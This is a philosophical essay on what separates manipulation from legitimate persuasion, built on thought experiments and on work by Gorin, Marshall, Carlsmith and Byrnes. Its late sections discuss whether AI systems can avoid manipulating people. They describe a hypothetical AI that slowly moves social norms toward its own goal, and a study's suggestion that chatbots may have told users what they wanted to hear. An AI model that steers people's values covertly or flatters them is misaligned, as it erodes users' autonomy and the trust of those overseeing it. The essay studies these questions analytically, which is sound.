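Suppose the woman's adviser shows her only the three most alarming of his forty documents. All three are accurate. She finds each one convincing as she reads it, keeps her money, and is grateful to him afterwards. But if she learned how he had chosen them, she would give them less weight and might invest after all.

Now suppose her brother slips a pill into her coffee, and overnight it makes her happy to work in his kitchen without pay. She would have refused the pill, and she couldn't approve of the change while she slept. When she is told about the pill the next day, she approves of it, but only because it also made her glad to have taken it.

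Suppose Jane enrolled in a music class only for the credit. She would have chosen another course if someone had told her that within two years she would give up climbing for concerts. But she finds something worth hearing in each new piece, and later she is glad she took the class. She doesn't mind learning that her teacher picked pieces that usually win students over, because she can still hear what is good in them.

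| Kind of endorsement | Alarming documents | Pill | Music class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior and informed | No | No | No |
| Concurrent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Retrospective | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Retrospective and informed | No | Yes | Yes |

Most people would want a test that allows the class and rejects the documents and the pill. No single row does this, but a test that requires both concurrent endorsement and informed retrospective endorsement gives the right answer in all three cases.

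The combined test fails if the pill works slowly. Suppose the brother offers her a weak pill every morning for a year and tells her exactly what it does. Each pill makes her slightly readier to work for nothing and slightly keener to take the next. She takes the first out of curiosity, approves of every later one, and is delighted at the end. She might have refused the first pill if she had thought about where the year would lead, but Jane would have refused the first lesson for the same reason.

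Unlike the class, the slow pill would have worked whatever the kitchen was like. But Carlsmith (2021) points out in *On the limits of idealized values* that people also grow attached to their home town and family, and would have grown attached to others if they had been born elsewhere. A test that rejected every influence of this kind would reject some attachments that nobody attributes to manipulation.

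### Manipulation that uses reasons

Many philosophers explain manipulation without mentioning endorsement. On their view, a manipulator always bypasses or subverts the other person's rational capacities, which include her ability to revise her beliefs logically, weigh her options by what she values, and act on her own judgement. The pill bypasses them. If this view were right, the filter would prevent manipulation, as it first seemed to.

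Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that manipulation does not always bypass people's reasoning. In one of his examples, a presidential candidate called Jones quotes Scripture at his rallies to win the votes of religious conservatives, although he doubts that it is true. Some voters conclude that he is like them and vote for him. Gorin thinks it plausible that Jones has manipulated these voters. But Jones has not bypassed their reasoning, because his plan works only if they recognise what looks like a reason to vote for him and act on it.

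A defender could reply that Jones has subverted the voters' reasoning, since they would probably have voted differently if they had known more. Gorin considers what "subvert" might mean. Some manipulators stir up fear or a compulsion that prevents people from thinking clearly, but others use a weakness that is already there. For example, a ninety-year-old patient demands an expensive treatment that her doctor has already decided not to give her. He tells her, truthfully, that 10% of patients do not survive it, rather than that 90% do. She decides it is too risky and "refuses" it, and they remain on good terms.

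The philosopher Claudia Mills makes another proposal, that manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones. But a manipulator who cares only about results will use good reasons whenever they work better. Suppose a man plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months, and until then gives her sound arguments and sensible advice to win her trust. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks he was manipulating her all along, although everything he told her was true and she had good reason to believe it.

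Informed endorsement handles these cases fairly well. Jones's voters would presumably object to how he won them over if they knew what he believed. If the friend found out about the plan, she would endorse only some of the effects of the man's advice. She could keep the beliefs she had formed from sound arguments, because the arguments would still be sound, but she would stop trusting him.

A filter that examines only what the sender says cannot detect this kind of manipulation. A devout candidate could give Jones's speech word for word without manipulating anyone. To tell the two candidates apart, the filter would have to take account of what each one believes and wants, which voters can rarely check.

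### Consent to persuasion

Gorin thinks manipulation is not always wrong. He describes a severely depressed patient who cannot bring herself to make a decision that fits her own considered judgement. Her doctor presents the options in a way that makes that decision easier. Gorin counts this as manipulation but sees nothing wrong with it, partly because the patient has good reasons, from her own point of view, to do what the doctor steers her towards.

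Endorsement could matter even more when it is informed and given in advance. Marshall suggests in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful* that a person may have no complaint about underhanded rhetorical tricks if she rationally agreed to let someone persuade her by any means and fully understood what might happen, because her consent removes the disrespect. Good consequences can justify lying to her, but they don't remove the disrespect, so the liar may still owe her an apology.

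Persuaders seldom have consent like this, and Marshall argues that without it even an honest attempt to give reasons can be disrespectful. His argument concerns beliefs that people hold largely for personal reasons and also regard as proof of their good judgement. He thinks many political beliefs are like this, and the woman's faith in the restaurant could be too. Suppose she keeps it mainly because doubting her brother would start a family quarrel, and she prides herself on judging businesses well. If her adviser discusses only the figures, he ignores what she stands to lose. If he tells her that family loyalty is behind her belief, he insults her judgement. If he quietly arranges for a favourite aunt to express doubts first, so that agreeing with him feels safe, he uses her loyalty to manipulate her.

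She might approve of the aunt's remarks at the time but resent the arrangement when she learns of it. Marshall thinks persuasion is often justified but may leave the persuader with something to make up for.

### Asking an idealised self

The woman who has taken the pill is not well placed to judge the change, and neither is Jane before she takes the class. A better judge might be an idealised version of the person, who has all the relevant facts, vividly understands what they mean and reasons without confusion. Some philosophers hold that what is valuable for a person is whatever this idealised self would value. On a corresponding test, an influence would be legitimate if her idealised self would endorse the change.

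The idea is most convincing when someone is wrong about a fact. In an example from Carlsmith, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot that feels nothing. If he knew this, he would stop caring about its happiness. Telling him the truth helps him by standards he already has.

Carlsmith has been sympathetic to this account of value, but he objects that it is circular and indeterminate, and that it makes people too passive.

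The circularity appears when we ask how to idealise someone. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would do the same to him, and that he would then regard it as a revelation. His idealised self might approve of the novel if he had read it and disapprove if he hadn't. To find out whether the novel is a good influence, we would first have to decide whether idealising him includes reading it.

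The altruist's present attitudes may not settle which process to use, because he may be torn about how to reflect. If they did settle it, he could never be mistaken about how to reflect. If his idealised attitudes settle it instead, the answer depends on which process of idealising produced them. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting procedure is the one that the best voting procedure would choose. The approval of the person a process produces is not enough either, because brainwashing can also produce approval, as the pill did.

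Indeterminacy arises because reflection has to happen in some order. Suppose two copies of Jane each read every book in a large library. One begins with the egoist novel and the other with the memoirs of a nurse. By the time each reaches the book the other read first, she may already hold values that lead her to dismiss it. They would then have the same information but endorse different things. Conditionalization would make them agree about the facts, but no comparable rule would make them care about the same things.

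An idealised self may also be too strange to trust. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy that wants to fill the world with tiny mirror-like machines and intricate patterns of light. It says these are far more valuable than happy puppies, but he cannot understand its reasons. He is unsure whether it has seen something precious or has simply become an alien.

One reply is that idealised selves might agree often enough to be useful. Carlsmith thinks few of his idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, so he can call that a mistake for him even if they disagree about much else. The woman could reject the pill on the same grounds if nearly all her plausible idealised selves would refuse it. But if some idealised Janes love concerts and others prefer climbing, the test can't settle the case of the music class.

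The objection about passivity would remain even if all the idealised selves agreed. Suppose a woman's only rule is to do whatever she would do with full information, and one day she gets full information. Her rule then amounts to doing whatever she would do in her own situation, so she learns nothing from it until she chooses. Carlsmith concludes that people must sometimes create their values by choosing them, and that they can treat their idealised selves as advisers without having to obey them. If he is right, Jane's endorsement of the class is partly a decision about who to become, which no idealised Jane could have made for her.

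### Counsel from machines

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes looks for a way to distinguish good counsel from manipulation. He wants to know whether future AI systems could have a reliable desire not to manipulate people. He reviews a range of proposals and finds none that solves his problem.

One proposal is to penalise the AI system for any difference between what a person wants after dealing with it and what she would have wanted if it had done nothing. Max Harms, who suggested this as a stopgap, admits that it would discourage even a talk about the history of philosophy. Byrnes objects that plain facts can also change what people want, though he later added that this objection might overstate the problem.

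Another option is to let the system guide a person only towards conclusions she would reach after unlimited reflection. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but he shares some of Carlsmith's doubts about whether such reflection has a definite result. He also doesn't know how to train a system to pursue such an abstract goal.

The proposal that best fits ordinary intuitions is that the system should provide information without caring what the person ends up wanting. It would rule out the woman's adviser if he chose documents to keep her from investing. But Byrnes argues that no system of the kind he has in mind could explain something new and difficult without caring whether the listener understood it, and that what people believe is closely connected to what they want. The proposal would also rule out Jane's teacher, who hopes her students will come to love music.

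A system could instead learn which conversations people consider good, and have only those. Byrnes worries that people's judgements can shift over time. The slow pill problem could then arise across a whole society. A system that followed social norms but also had a strong goal of its own might gradually move the norms towards that goal while regarding everything it said as helpful advice.

Byrnes thinks manipulation is so hard to define because people call an act the result of manipulation when it seems to originate in someone else's free will, which makes sense only if a person's will has no causes of its own. He says people also tend to call an influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't. Ideally, he says, they would judge the influence in advance, because someone who has been brainwashed will be happy about it afterwards.

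His explanation seems incomplete, because people can distinguish kinds of cause without believing in an uncaused will. The accounts and the pill can each cause the woman to change her plans, but only the accounts give her evidence. Byrnes presents his pessimism as a current guess. A commenter on his essay suggests that a natural definition may exist, since the parts of any general intelligence have to work on separate problems without overwriting each other's goals. Byrnes replies that human minds do not have such separate parts.

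### Comparison with public deliberation

Researchers can also study influence without defining manipulation, by comparing it with a process that people already regard as fair. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses *deliberative polls*, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. The organisers survey a representative sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree, and then survey them again. Hewitt and colleagues argue that participants who change their minds do so mainly because they recognise reasons they endorse. People who disagree about taxes may still agree that a deliberative poll is a fair way to think about taxes.

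The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered taxes and benefits, voting, climate and energy, and how chatbots should behave. The researchers recruited 4,088 people in the United States and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters of the participants were to discuss their topic with the model, while the rest, a control group, chatted with it about travel. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone. Discussions of the assigned topics lasted ten minutes on average.

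About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the general political questions and 1.30 points on the questions about chatbots. The average shift on each proposal tended to resemble the one in the original polls. If the two sets of shifts were unrelated, a link this strong would appear by chance about 2% of the time for the political questions and 1% for the chatbot questions. Hewitt and colleagues found no such link in the control group, so merely talking to a chatbot does not seem to explain it. They also found no significant overall difference between the six models.

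Deliberation in the polls had brought participants' opinions closer together, but after the conversations with models, opinions were slightly more spread out. Their standard deviation rose by about 0.1 points, although the difference from the control group was not quite statistically significant. The gap between Democrats and Republicans had shrunk by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but their data do not confirm this.

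The comparison is somewhat reassuring about the overall direction of these models' influence, but it cannot show that any particular person changed her mind for reasons she would endorse. Suppose a model used flattery to move one user up three points and another down two. Their average shift, half a point upwards, might match a poll perfectly. Deliberation may also lead people to the wrong answer, in which case a model whose effect differed from the poll's would be the better influence. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge this and do not recommend training models to match the polls.

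### A stricter promise

The woman's adviser could protect her better by promising instead to send only inputs whose effect on her she would endorse beforehand if she knew how and why he had chosen them. He could still show her the accounts, but he could not use the photograph of her parents' café to make her invest or rely on the three alarming documents to put her off. If a candidate made the same promise to religious voters, Jones's speech would break it.

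The stricter promise would also exclude some good influences. A teacher who made it could not have changed the Jane who enrolled only for the credit. The adviser could suggest that theft caused the bad winter only if the woman had approved some general practice that allowed it, and the more general the practice, the more it lets him do.

A sender can serve his own interests even when the receiver's endorsement is informed. In the prosecutor example, the judge knows that the prosecutor designed his test to win convictions, but she still approves of how a positive result changes her credence because her own rule for updating requires it. Informed endorsement also does not correct a bad policy. A racist may fully understand why someone has sent him a racist pamphlet and be glad to have it.

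The sender may also be able to change what the recipient will endorse. A comment on the online post *Boundary Violations vs Boundary Dissolution* compares an agent's boundary to a membrane that lets some things in and keeps others out. It says that the agent configures this membrane itself, and that manipulation or damage can cause it to let in harmful things. For example, the adviser might first give the woman accurate reports of accounting frauds, until she trusts local gossip more than audited accounts. She would then approve of hearing rumours she would once have ignored.

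If he had already made the stricter promise when he sent the reports, it would rule out that plan. The promise would not help her if someone had changed her policy before he made it. For example, if her brother gave her the pill last year, an adviser who makes the promise today will respect her wish to work for nothing.
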